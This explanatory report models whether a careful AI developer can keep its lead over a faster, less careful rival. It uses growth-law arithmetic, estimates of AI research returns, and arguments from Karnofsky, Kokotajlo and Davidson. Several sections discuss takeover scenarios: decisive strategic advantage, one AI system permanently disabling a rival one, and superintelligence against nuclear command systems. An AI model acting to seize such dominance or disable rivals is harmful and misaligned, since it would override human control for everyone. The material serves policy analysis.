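# Can a careful developer stay ahead of a slightly less careful rival?

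## The argument and what it assumes

When two parties develop the same powerful technology, the more careful one is usually slower. Tests take time, a failed test sends work back to an earlier stage, and people who write safeguards are not building the next version. A head start can offset the delay for a while. If each advance also helps to produce the next, the careful party's lead might even grow, although care slows it at every step. But the same feedback would help the faster party just as much once it got in front. Most of the writing on this question concerns artificial intelligence, because AI companies have begun to use their systems to build the next ones.

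A careful developer, C, starts slightly ahead of a rival, R. R takes slightly less care and, at the same level of technology, progresses slightly faster. Both take some care but neither is perfect, and the gap between them is small enough that the outcome is not obvious.

### Racing through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compared the development of very powerful AI to a race across mined ground in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). Every racer hopes to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine, and a single mine could endanger them all. In a longer post on the same problem, he named two dangers that a careful developer has to balance. Action risk is the danger that the developer's own system, deployed too early, causes the catastrophe. Inaction risk is the danger that somebody less careful deploys such a system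 while the careful developer holds back.

Karnofsky hoped that, at any given time, careful actors together would have enough power to stop careless ones from deploying dangerous systems, or at least to stop those systems from doing catastrophic harm. Careful actors cannot achieve this by staying out of the race, since the careless would then have the strongest systems. He did not think the race would be easy to win. Even if a project could make its systems both powerful and safe with about 10% more effort than dangerous ones would take, he found the prospect nerve-wracking, because so many players might not put in the extra effort. The 10% figure is an optimistic supposition, and he offered no measurement to support it.

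*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is a long interview about Karnofsky's four-part "playbook" for reducing the risk, which includes the idea that a careful developer's lead could compound. Suppose careful developers obtain AI systems that are roughly as able as people and reliably do what their developers intend. They could use those systems for safety research, computer security and watching for dangerous projects elsewhere. A small lead could then grow into a large one and keep compounding, partly because buyers and governments will widely use a system they regard as safe, which brings its developers money and computing power, and partly because the developers use each generation of systems in research on the next.

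Karnofsky listed ways this could fail. Safety methods that work on one generation of systems may stop working on a more capable one. Dangerous systems may do catastrophic damage even when safe systems have several times their resources. Careless developers may also invest more and pull ahead. In his worked scenario, the careful company has a generous head start of more than six months, but less than two years, before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system.

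### The same feedback, the opposite conclusion

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses similar considerations to conclude that reckless companies will end up ahead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.) Its argument has four premises. More capable AI companies develop their capabilities faster than less capable ones. Companies with higher safety standards develop more slowly. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe. And unless the law requires every company to adopt the safeguards that outside researchers propose, careful companies will adopt more of them than reckless ones.

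On this view, good safety research can backfire. Each new safeguard slows only the companies conscientious enough to adopt it. Their rivals pull ahead, and investment and self-improving AI then widen the gap until the careful companies hardly matter. If safety research and regulation are both weak, the post argues, careful companies are at only a small disadvantage, which luck or a single breakthrough can overcome. Its preferred outcome combines strong research with strong enforcement, so that safeguards slow every company.

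The post calls the premise that care slows a developer down "perhaps the weakest" of the four, and its caveats are good. A company that skips its checks may suffer a failure that delays it more than the checks would have. Customers worried about data leaks may prefer the safer supplier. Better research may make the tests themselves quick.

A larger difficulty is that the first two premises can work against each other. If more capable companies progress faster and more careful ones progress more slowly, then when a company is both ahead and careful, its lead speeds it up and its care slows it down. The post does not need to establish which effect is stronger, because it begins with leading companies of similar capability, where even a small difference in speed decides who gets in front. Karnofsky instead begins with the careful side already ahead. Both arguments rely on the same feedback,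 but neither compares the sizes of the two effects on C.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might soon leave a careful company with nothing to spare for safety. Karnofsky thought this was a strong possibility, but said the point "cuts both directions" because many people expect an advantage in AI to reinforce itself until one company pulls far ahead.

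People who want faster development also use this feedback to argue for speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a claim by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that whoever first leads in AI gains compounding advantages that nobody else can overcome. If that is true, every month a developer spends on safety checks seriously hurts its chance of taking the lead. The paper disputes the conclusion and argues that a country that races without safeguards may end up less secure.

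The question has also shaped policy at Anthropic, which describes itself as careful. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will handle catastrophic risks, the company considers what would happen if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went on without strong ones. It says the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Karnofsky led the work on this version of the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. He discloses that he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so the essay and the policy are hardly independent sources.

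### Five premises

The hopeful argument says that C, being ahead, will stay ahead and probably extend its lead, in spite of its care. It needs five things to be true, or near enough to true:

1. Capability speeds its own growth.
2. Care costs little speed.
3. Advances stay with whoever made them.
4. The rival does not respond in a way that cancels the lead.
5. No accident by the rival ends the race for both.

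The extreme case of capability speeding its own growth is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system creates a better AI system, which creates a better one still, and so on (Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). Milder forms could also support the argument, such as a company whose good products bring in the money to develop its next ones. In either case, the feedback must be strong enough to outweigh whatever makes later advances harder than earlier ones. Conitzer argues that researchers do not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would probably lead, so confident claims about its strength deserve some caution.

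The speed penalty, written *e*, is the fraction by which R outpaces C at equal capability because C takes more care. The literature also calls it the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company can keep this penalty very small and still get large safety benefits if it does the expensive research early and ends up with methods that are cheap to run. He also expects the penalty to be partly offset because some of the best engineers want to work where people take safety seriously. The Effective Altruism Forum post presents the opposite view, listing costs that include computing power for tests, retraining after failed tests, and profitable contracts that a careful company turns down.

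The leader's advances also help the follower, through publication, imitation, hiring, trade or theft. This diffusion works against C however strong the feedback is. Karnofsky advised careful developers to spread knowledge that makes systems safer and guard knowledge that makes them more powerful, but he admitted that the two often overlap. Theft worried him in particular, because someone who steals a copy of a trained model gets most of what the owner paid for and may be much less careful with it.

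R's behaviour can change. If R sees itself falling behind, it can cut its remaining safeguards, which raises *e*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who lagged in a stylised race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. R might also relax if C slowed down, but Karnofsky does not count on it. He thinks too many developers do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and that if Anthropic withdrew, the others would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

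How an accident affects C depends on who suffers it. A private accident removes only the party that caused it, so R's carelessness could let C win. A shared accident ends the race for everybody. In either case, the quantity to watch is the hazard rate, the chance of an accident per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The minefield analogy assumes shared accidents, so Karnofsky's own picture breaks the fifth premise. Staying ahead does not stop R from causing a shared accident, which is why he asks the careful side to contain the others as well as outrun them.

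### Terms and a running example

Calculating whether a careful developer can stay ahead requires treating capability, the level of technology a party has reached, as a single number. This simplification deserves some suspicion, because real systems can be ahead at one task and behind at another. A lead can then be stated in two ways. The lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The lead ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's on the same date. Measuring capability differently can change the ratio, but it doesn't change the lead in time as long as the new measure ranks every level in the same order.

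Feedback strength, written *b*, is how strongly capability raises its own growth rate. If C and R also stand for the capability that each party has reached, a simple rule for their growth is:

C's growth rate = g × C^b

R's growth rate = (1 + e) × g × R^b

Here "growth rate" means proportional growth per month, and g sets a pace common to both parties. At b = 0, capability doesn't affect the growth rate, and both parties grow exponentially. Above 0, growth accelerates. At b = 0.5, for example, a party that doubles its capability raises its own growth rate by about 41%. Below 0, growth slows down, as it would if the easy discoveries came first. Every statement about R's speed has to specify "at equal capability" because R starts behind, and whenever b is above 0, C's higher capability raises C's growth rate, which works against R's advantage from *e*.

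In the example used throughout, C starts three months ahead, measured at its own pace, and doubles its capability every four months. R is 10% faster at equal capability. C's lead is three quarters of a doubling, so the lead ratio is 2^0.75, or about 1.68. If b = 0, R doubles its capability in about 3.6 months and would reach C's starting level in about 2.7 months. For any other value of b, the doubling time changes as capability grows, so the four-month figure applies only at the start.

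These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual pair of developers. The 10% loosely corresponds to Karnofsky's supposition. If safety takes 10% more effort and progress is proportional to effort, a rival with equal resources that skips the extra work moves 10% faster. Three months is less favorable to C than the six months or more in his scenario.

### What counts as winning

If "winning" means arriving first, the race needs a finish line, a capability level at which it is decided, and not every race has one. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. The paper also warns that those prepared to abandon safety may get there first.

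Staying ahead can also mean arriving first without an accident. If R arrives before C but causes an accident in doing so, the order of arrival doesn't matter. C can fail in this sense too. Care makes a system more likely to be safe, but luck also plays a part, so C may finish its tests and find that nobody should deploy its system.

Finally, winning can mean holding the larger share of capability in the long run. If the finish line is close and the race continues beyond it, C can cross first and R can still overtake later. Containment depends on shares, and it may require a large one. Karnofsky remarked to 80,000 Hours that the good side has usually won when it had 90% of the resources. In the running example, C's three-month lead gives it about 63% of the two parties' combined capability at the start. To hold 90%, C would need nine times R's capability, which is a lead of nearly thirteen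 months if capability doubles every four months.

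## What compounding does to a head start

Suppose R takes exactly as much care as C, so the two are equally fast, and neither learns from the other. C's only advantage is that it began earlier. Under the growth rule above, a party's speed depends only on the capability it has reached, so R retraces C's path. If C needed five weeks to get from one level to the next, R will too. C's lead in time never changes, whether growth is speeding up, slowing down or holding steady.

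Compounding alone cannot turn a three-month lead into a six-month one, or erase it. C often looks as if it is pulling away because it has better tools than R on any given date, and so may make more progress that month. But R will have those tools when it reaches the same level, and will then make the same progress.

### Three growth laws

The lead ratio can change, and the direction depends on *b*. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones used this kind of growth rule to re-examine the old suggestion that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, explains that the outcome in their version depends on a single parameter. Growth decays toward zero if each further gain is harder to win than the last, while capability becomes infinite in a finite time if returns increase. The economist Basil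 Halperin writes the same rule with phi in place of *b*, and his condition for a runaway is that phi is above zero.

To put numbers on this, set C's starting capability at 1. Doubling in four months means that g is about 0.173 per month. For any *b* other than 0, the rule has a convenient property: C^(−b) falls by the same amount, b × g, every month (if *b* is negative, it rises). R^(−b) does the same, so the difference between them stays constant. Dividing that difference by b × g gives the lead in time, L. The lead ratio after t months is then:

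Slowing growth (b below 0): C / R = ((S + t) / (S + t − L))^(1/|b|)

Exponential growth (b = 0): C / R = 2^(L/4)

Accelerating growth (b above 0): C / R = ((S − t + L) / (S − t))^(1/b)

S is 1 / (|b| × g), or about 11.5 months when *b* is −0.5 or 0.5. If growth is slowing, S is the time C would already have spent growing from zero under the same rule. If growth is accelerating, S is the time left before C reaches infinity under the formula.

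The table gives the lead ratio in the running example, with R as fast as C at equal capability.

| Months from the start | Slowing (b = −0.5) | Exponential (b = 0) | Accelerating (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 1.39 | 1.68 | 2.62 |
| 9 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 5.51 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 1.68 | 53.7 |
| Lead in time, at every date | 2.6 months | 3.0 months | 3.4 months |

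The leads in the bottom row differ slightly because C's head start is three months of progress at C's current pace, and R has to cover that ground from a lower level of capability. R needs 3.4 months if growth accelerates with capability, because it moves more slowly at that level, and 2.6 months if growth slows with capability, because it moves faster there.

With slowing growth, the lead is a large part of C's history at first and a small part later, so the ratio falls toward 1. It is 1.17 after two years and 1.04 after ten. With accelerating growth, the ratio depends on how the lead compares with the time C has left. At month 11, C has about half a month left and R has almost four, so the ratio has jumped to more than 50.

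No real technology becomes infinitely capable, so the accelerating formula has to fail before month 11.5, and the last figure in that column deserves little trust. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek) distinguishes this kind of growth, which would produce infinite output in finite time, from a milder kind in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date.

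The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, that ratio will be the same in a century. If both follow the same accelerating path, with no trade or copying between them, the larger economy's share of the combined total approaches 100%. Davidson models this with the b = 1 case, where the effect is stronger than in the table.

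### Fast growth and accelerating growth

Whether a head start widens in ratio therefore depends on the sign of *b*, which can't be inferred from fast progress alone. If a leader and a follower both keep doubling their capability every week, the ratio between them stays constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that more computing power, money or researchers can speed up AI progress without strengthening the feedback, so rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the progress is amplifying itself.

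*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loops shows whether an initial gain produces further gains large enough to keep progress accelerating. The paper's back-of-the-envelope estimate, which is tentative but the best available, is that the loops are not yet strong enough for that, although they seem to be strengthening. In the terms used here, that roughly means *b* is not yet above zero but may be rising.

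A post for Open Philanthropy on long-run economic history found that the human economy has, on average, grown faster as it became larger. This gives some support for expecting acceleration, but it describes one world economy over a very long period and is weak evidence about two companies over the next year.

### Kokotajlo's argument

A lead matters most if it would allow its holder to overpower everybody else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this position a decisive strategic advantage, in which an actor's technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether an actor has such an advantage depends on what everybody else has. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

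Bostrom's readers soon disagreed about how fast AI would have to improve to give anyone such an advantage. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post by Katja Grace, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could be enough, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Christiano later said he expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project would get far enough ahead, because there would always be others only slightly less powerful that could combine against the leader.

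Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted Christiano's picture but not this conclusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate. He did not assume that the project would use it. A careful project might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI development, which is close to the containment Karnofsky hopes for.

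He began with military history, claiming that since the Industrial Revolution the strongest country has several times been able to defeat the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. He used chess's Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. Fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition.

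If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in the future. Kokotajlo thought leads of about a year were normal among technology projects. A well-funded project could also keep its discoveries to itself for several years. In his simple model, each project can use public discoveries and its own private ones. The leading project produces private discoveries slightly faster than the runner-up, so the gap between them grows. He expected the gap to grow much faster once discoveries also sped up research.

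The historical part is guesswork, as he more or less admitted when he said he was no historian, and nobody can test the comparison between 1939 and 1910 in a real war. One of his conversions also looks too generous. He said that a lead that had shrunk to six months would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months equals 5 to 50 years. It reaches the 30 years he needed only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

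### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo promised to publish a much better version within two weeks. In a note added to the post, he explained that he never did because he found a big mistake in the argument while working on it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), which he had posted by January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in time.

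He illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows all the way up the ramp, but the second car passes every point, there and on the highway, exactly three seconds after the first.

Suppose both cars gain three meters per second every second. Six seconds after the first car enters the ramp, it has covered 54 meters and the second, which entered three seconds later, has covered 13.5, so they are 40.5 meters apart. After another six seconds, the distances are 216 and 121.5 meters, and the gap is 94.5 meters. The gap in meters has more than doubled, the gap in time is still three seconds, and the ratio of the distances has fallen from 4 to less than 1.8. Steady acceleration follows the b = −0.5 law from the table, so a car's percentage growth in distance covered keeps falling even as its speed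 rises.

A lead in ideas can also grow in number while staying the same in time. In the model in Kokotajlo's review, a project discovers new ideas in proportion to the number it can already use, so its stock of ideas grows exponentially if every project keeps its ideas private. In his example, one project has 100 private ideas and another has 10. After one doubling they have 200 and 20. The lead has grown from 90 ideas to 180, but the leader still has ten times as many, and the follower would still take just as long to reach the leader's current total. In 2019 Kokotajlo had shown that the lead in ideas would grow, but his argument required a lead of a certain number of months or years.

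After the correction, he still believed that the lead in time needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of roughly that length are already common. But he gave up his reason for thinking that the leader would keep or extend its lead. He also argued that leads in time tend to shrink when much of the progress is shared, and concluded that he had overturned his own argument and reached something close to its opposite. When a reader pressed him, he guessed that a decisive advantage was still "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods.

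If nobody shares anything, his original conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Suppose a project is one year ahead. If progress runs at 10 times the industrial pace, the project would need a three-year lead to dominate, so one year is not enough. At 30 times the pace, it needs only the one year it already has. This depends entirely on the claim that the required lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress, which rests on comparing old fleets and air forces.

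### What a fixed lead is worth

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe", and called his model "a bit janky". The question needs a fuller answer because C's prospects look very different under the two measures.

If power depends on the lead ratio, a fixed lead in time becomes more valuable as growth accelerates. In the accelerating column of the table, C's share rises from 63% to 90%, the share Karnofsky associated with the good side winning, in just under ten months. By then C has nine times R's capability and would be doubling its own about every 18 days. If growth stays exponential at the original pace, C's share stays at 63%.

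Kokotajlo used this reasoning again in the comments on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if everything moves 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead is like a 50-year military lead. Davidson agreed that the advantage could be very large. He estimated that in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might mean a millionfold difference in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. He compared that to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter.

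But Davidson added that the followers would get AI about as good once the explosion fizzled out. In the table's accelerating case, C has 5.5 times R's capability at month 9. If C then hits a ceiling, R reaches it 3.4 months later and the ratio falls to 1. C therefore has to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one before R catches up. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have time for this, because it could use its superior AI to build factories and robots until it controlled more than half of the economic capacity that mattered for further growth. Davidson was less sure that physical industry could expand so quickly. He thought it might take years, which would give the others time to catch up.

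The ratio also depends on the units. On a scale that counts doublings, as an index of test scores might, exponential growth is a straight line and C's ratio falls toward 1. So a claim about the ratio is only informative in units that power depends on, such as economic output or the number of working weapons.

For some purposes, the lead in time decides the result instead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, modeled a contest between two powerful AI systems, in which the first can permanently disable the second unless the second has prepared a defense. The first system succeeds if

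attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the second system trails the first. The speed at which the systems develop drops out of the condition, because the model assumes that both take equally long to become dangerous. The lag is then simply the fixed lead in time. In one of their examples the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defense about 3, and the first system almost certainly wins. In another, the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defense still takes 3. The first system's chance is then about 0.3%.

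In the running example, suppose C needs ten weeks to build a position that R cannot challenge. R is 13 weeks behind and would need another two weeks to protect itself once it had comparable technology, so C finishes with five weeks to spare. Now suppose R can protect itself in two weeks with the technology it already has. R no longer needs to catch up first, so C finishes eight weeks too late. However large the lead ratio has become, C's lead helps here only if C can use its better technology to cut its own ten weeks to less than two.

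Nuclear weapons are the obvious defense that a follower may already have. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives reasons for doubt. If AI takes months or years to become vastly more capable, China would probably have time to notice an American lead and respond. Even a superintelligent system would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal before its owner acted, since a country can keep its nuclear command systems off every outside network.

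The first atomic bombs are a rough historical test of both measures, and the result fits neither well. As Kokotajlo mentioned in 2019, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its bomb, even with spies inside the American project. During those years the lead ratio in atomic weapons was infinite. Yet participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world. One thought it might have, by attacking Soviet cities while quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, that American bombers might not have got through its air defenses, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Although four years was a long lead, the United States had only a few bombs in the first year.

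## When a slightly faster rival overtakes

Now suppose R progresses 10% faster than C at equal capability. R still passes through every level that C passed through, but spends less time on each. R starts three months behind, and each month it makes the progress that took C 1.1 months, so it catches up after 30 months.

In general, if neither party learns from the other, R overtakes after

(lead in time) / e

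The lead here is the time a follower as fast as C would need to reach C's level. This formula and the conditions derived from it below are this report's own arithmetic on the growth rule, not published results. The formula holds whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, because R's growth follows the same pattern as C's and differs only in speed.

C can therefore win only if the race ends early enough:

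C's time to the finish line < (lead in time) / e

With exponential growth, C doubles its capability 7.5 times in those 30 months and reaches about 181 times its starting level. If the finish line is at 100 times that level, C crosses it after 26.6 months, about nine days before R. If the line is at 1,000 times, R arrives first, by almost four weeks. Halving the speed penalty to 5% or doubling C's lead would keep C ahead for 60 months instead of 30.

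C does worse when growth slows. At b = −0.5, C's lead in time is 2.6 months, so R overtakes after about 26 months. That is only slightly sooner, but C has grown only elevenfold by then, so the finish line has to be much lower for C to win.

The outcome after R overtakes C also depends on *b*. With exponential growth, R's advantage doubles every 40 months and C's share of the combined capability shrinks toward zero. With slowing growth, R's advantage levels off. Biologists know this result from work on the origin of life. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) applies the same growth law to populations of self-copying molecules. Exponential growth leads to "survival of the fittest", accelerating growth to "survival of the common", and slowing growth to "survival of everybody".

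In the slowing case, their formula makes each type's final share proportional to its speed to the power 1/|b|. At b = −0.5, R ends up with 1.1² = 1.21 times C's capability, and C keeps about 45% of the total. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* added randomness to such models and found that large populations and small differences in speed let the vast majority of types coexist. So a careful developer that loses the lead under slowing growth still keeps a substantial share of total capability, though that helps little if R has already crossed a finish line.

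### The tipping point

With accelerating growth, C can stay ahead although R is faster at every level. The lead ratio C / R rises whenever C's proportional growth rate is the higher one. Under the growth rule, after cancelling the common pace g, that means

C^b > (1 + e) × R^b

Dividing both sides by R^b gives

(lead ratio)^b > 1 + e

If b is above zero and this condition holds at the start, the ratio rises, which makes the left side larger. The condition therefore continues to hold, and C stays ahead permanently. If the left side starts out smaller than 1 + e, the ratio falls, which makes the left side even smaller, and R eventually overtakes. If the two sides are equal, the parties grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. At b = 0 the left side is always 1, so no head start is large enough.

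This is consistent with the overtaking formula. The formula puts R level with C after 34 months when b = 0.5, but under that growth law C reaches infinity after 11.5 months, before R can catch up. C stays ahead if its lead in time is longer than *e* times the time it has left before reaching infinity. With R 10% faster (*e* = 0.1) and 11.5 months to go, C needs a lead of about five weeks.

With a four-month doubling time and a 10% penalty, C needs a lead of 0.55 / *b* months, counted at its starting pace. A three-month lead gives a ratio of 1.68, and 1.68^*b* exceeds 1.1 when *b* is above about 0.18. A one-month lead gives a ratio of 1.19, so *b* must be above about 0.55.

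The table shows the lead ratio at b = 0.5 for three different head starts. R is 10% faster in all of them.

| Months from the start | 3-month lead | 1.2-month lead | 1-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 2.28 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 3.98 | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 28 | 1.70 | 0.81 |
| 11.4 | 294 | 3.5 | 0.11 |

The last two head starts differ by six days and fall on either side of the tipping point, which is at 1.1 months. For nine months the two races look nearly the same, with C modestly ahead in both. By month 11.4, C has three and a half times R's capability in one race and about a ninth of it in the other. The extra six days change only which developer grows slightly faster, and feedback then enlarges that difference.

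The lead ratio and *b* both depend on the units of capability. But measuring capability by its square squares the ratio and halves *b*, so (lead ratio)^b stays the same. This quantity is the factor by which C's higher level speeds up its growth, and the question is whether it is larger than R's advantage from taking less care.

Published arguments that acceleration rewards the leader often leave out the second factor. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This is right for equally fast rivals, but a faster follower may end up winning.

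Davidson's model of national economies for Forethought also gives every country the same growth parameters. In his b = 1 case, Britain could overtake an American economy eight times its size only if it grew more than eight times as fast at equal size, so America could be slightly slower at equal size and still stay ahead. But he also argues that any trading bloc with just over half of world output could outgrow the rest, as 51 equally rich people could leave 49 behind. The 51 have only 1.04 times the output of the 49, so if taking more care made them about 4% slower at equal size, the 49 would outgrow them.

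### How strong is the feedback?

Economists usually estimate the strength of feedback in AI research using *r*, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If *r* is above 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, show how *r* leads to a growth law. Their 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They write A for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labor:

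dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how strongly extra labor speeds progress, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labor, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which makes *b* equal to λ − β, and *r* is λ / β.

Chan and colleagues average another team's estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *b* is about 0.39. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. In the running example, 0.39 lies between the two thresholds. C stays ahead with a three-month lead but loses with a one-month lead, and the tipping point is about six weeks.

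Other estimates put the tipping point elsewhere. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a new estimate alongside several of these, including those by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess, Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill for vision and language models. The last column below is this report's own calculation. It assumes a four-month doubling time, a 10% penalty and β = 1, which is close to the average above and makes *b* equal to r − 1.

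| Estimate | Central *r* | Range | Lead C needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | No lead is enough |
| Tadepalli, AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.8 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.1 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 19 days |

C's three-month lead is enough if *r* is above about 1.18. Four of the five ranges include values below 1, where no lead is enough, and at the low end of the fifth, C would need a lead of about eight months. So the evidence is too uncertain to show whether C stays ahead, although the central estimates tend to favor C.

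These figures are less certain than their decimals suggest. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some apparent software progress may have depended on the extra hardware, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Researchers often measure research labor by counting the people who publish papers, which could make the estimates too high or too low.

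The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but Tadepalli and Ord both cap λ at 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *r* stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, *b* falls to 0.28, and C needs a lead of two months instead of six weeks.

Tadepalli also questions whether one number can describe the feedback. Treating AI research as a single quantity implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of computing power gets done on those tasks. If only efficiency grows, everyone eventually has to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability grows, the same computing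 power is spread more thinly across more tasks. The long-run rate of progress therefore depends on whichever of the two has the lower returns.

With computing power and human labor fixed, the returns come out at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions for self-sustaining acceleration held in 49% of simulated combinations of inputs, and the median of the lower return was 0.99. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the inputs only span the published evidence. Still, in about half of these combinations *b* is at or below zero, and C would lose the lead because of its care if the race went on long enough. Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would remove more of the uncertainty than data on everything else combined.

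Most of these estimates also assume that AI does all AI research. The feedback is weaker while humans still do an important part of it, and Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimated that this weaker feedback falls below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

### A pause, a slower pace or a test for every generation

So far care has slowed C by a constant percentage. Whether that is realistic depends on what the care consists of.

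A one-off delay shortens C's lead by exactly the length of the delay. If C stops for two months to secure its computers and then moves as fast as R, a three-month lead shrinks to one month and stays at one month under any growth law. C keeps the lead if the delay is shorter than its head start.

A proportional slowdown shrinks the lead continuously, by about three days a month when *e* is 10%. It describes a developer that permanently assigns part of its staff and computers to safety. The size of the penalty depends on λ. If safety takes 10% more effort and the two parties have equal resources, R is 10% faster when λ is 1 and 14% faster when λ is 1.40. When λ is 0.5, R is only 5% faster, because its extra researchers mostly get in each other's way.

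The share that C assigns to safety may also have to grow as the technology becomes more dangerous. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models the effect with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Diverting a constant share of research labor only postpones the point at which capability becomes infinite. A rising share that reaches 47% at ten times today's capability, and 85% at a thousand times, slows growth from faster than exponential to exponential. If C did this and R didn't, C's *b* would be zero while R's was still 0.39, and R would eventually overtake C however large C's head start was.

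Testing each new generation of the technology for a fixed period puts a developer at a greater disadvantage as generations take less time to build. Suppose C tests for half a month longer than R before using each generation to build the next. If a generation takes five months to build, R is 10% faster. If it takes one month, R is 50% faster, and if it takes half a month, R is twice as fast.

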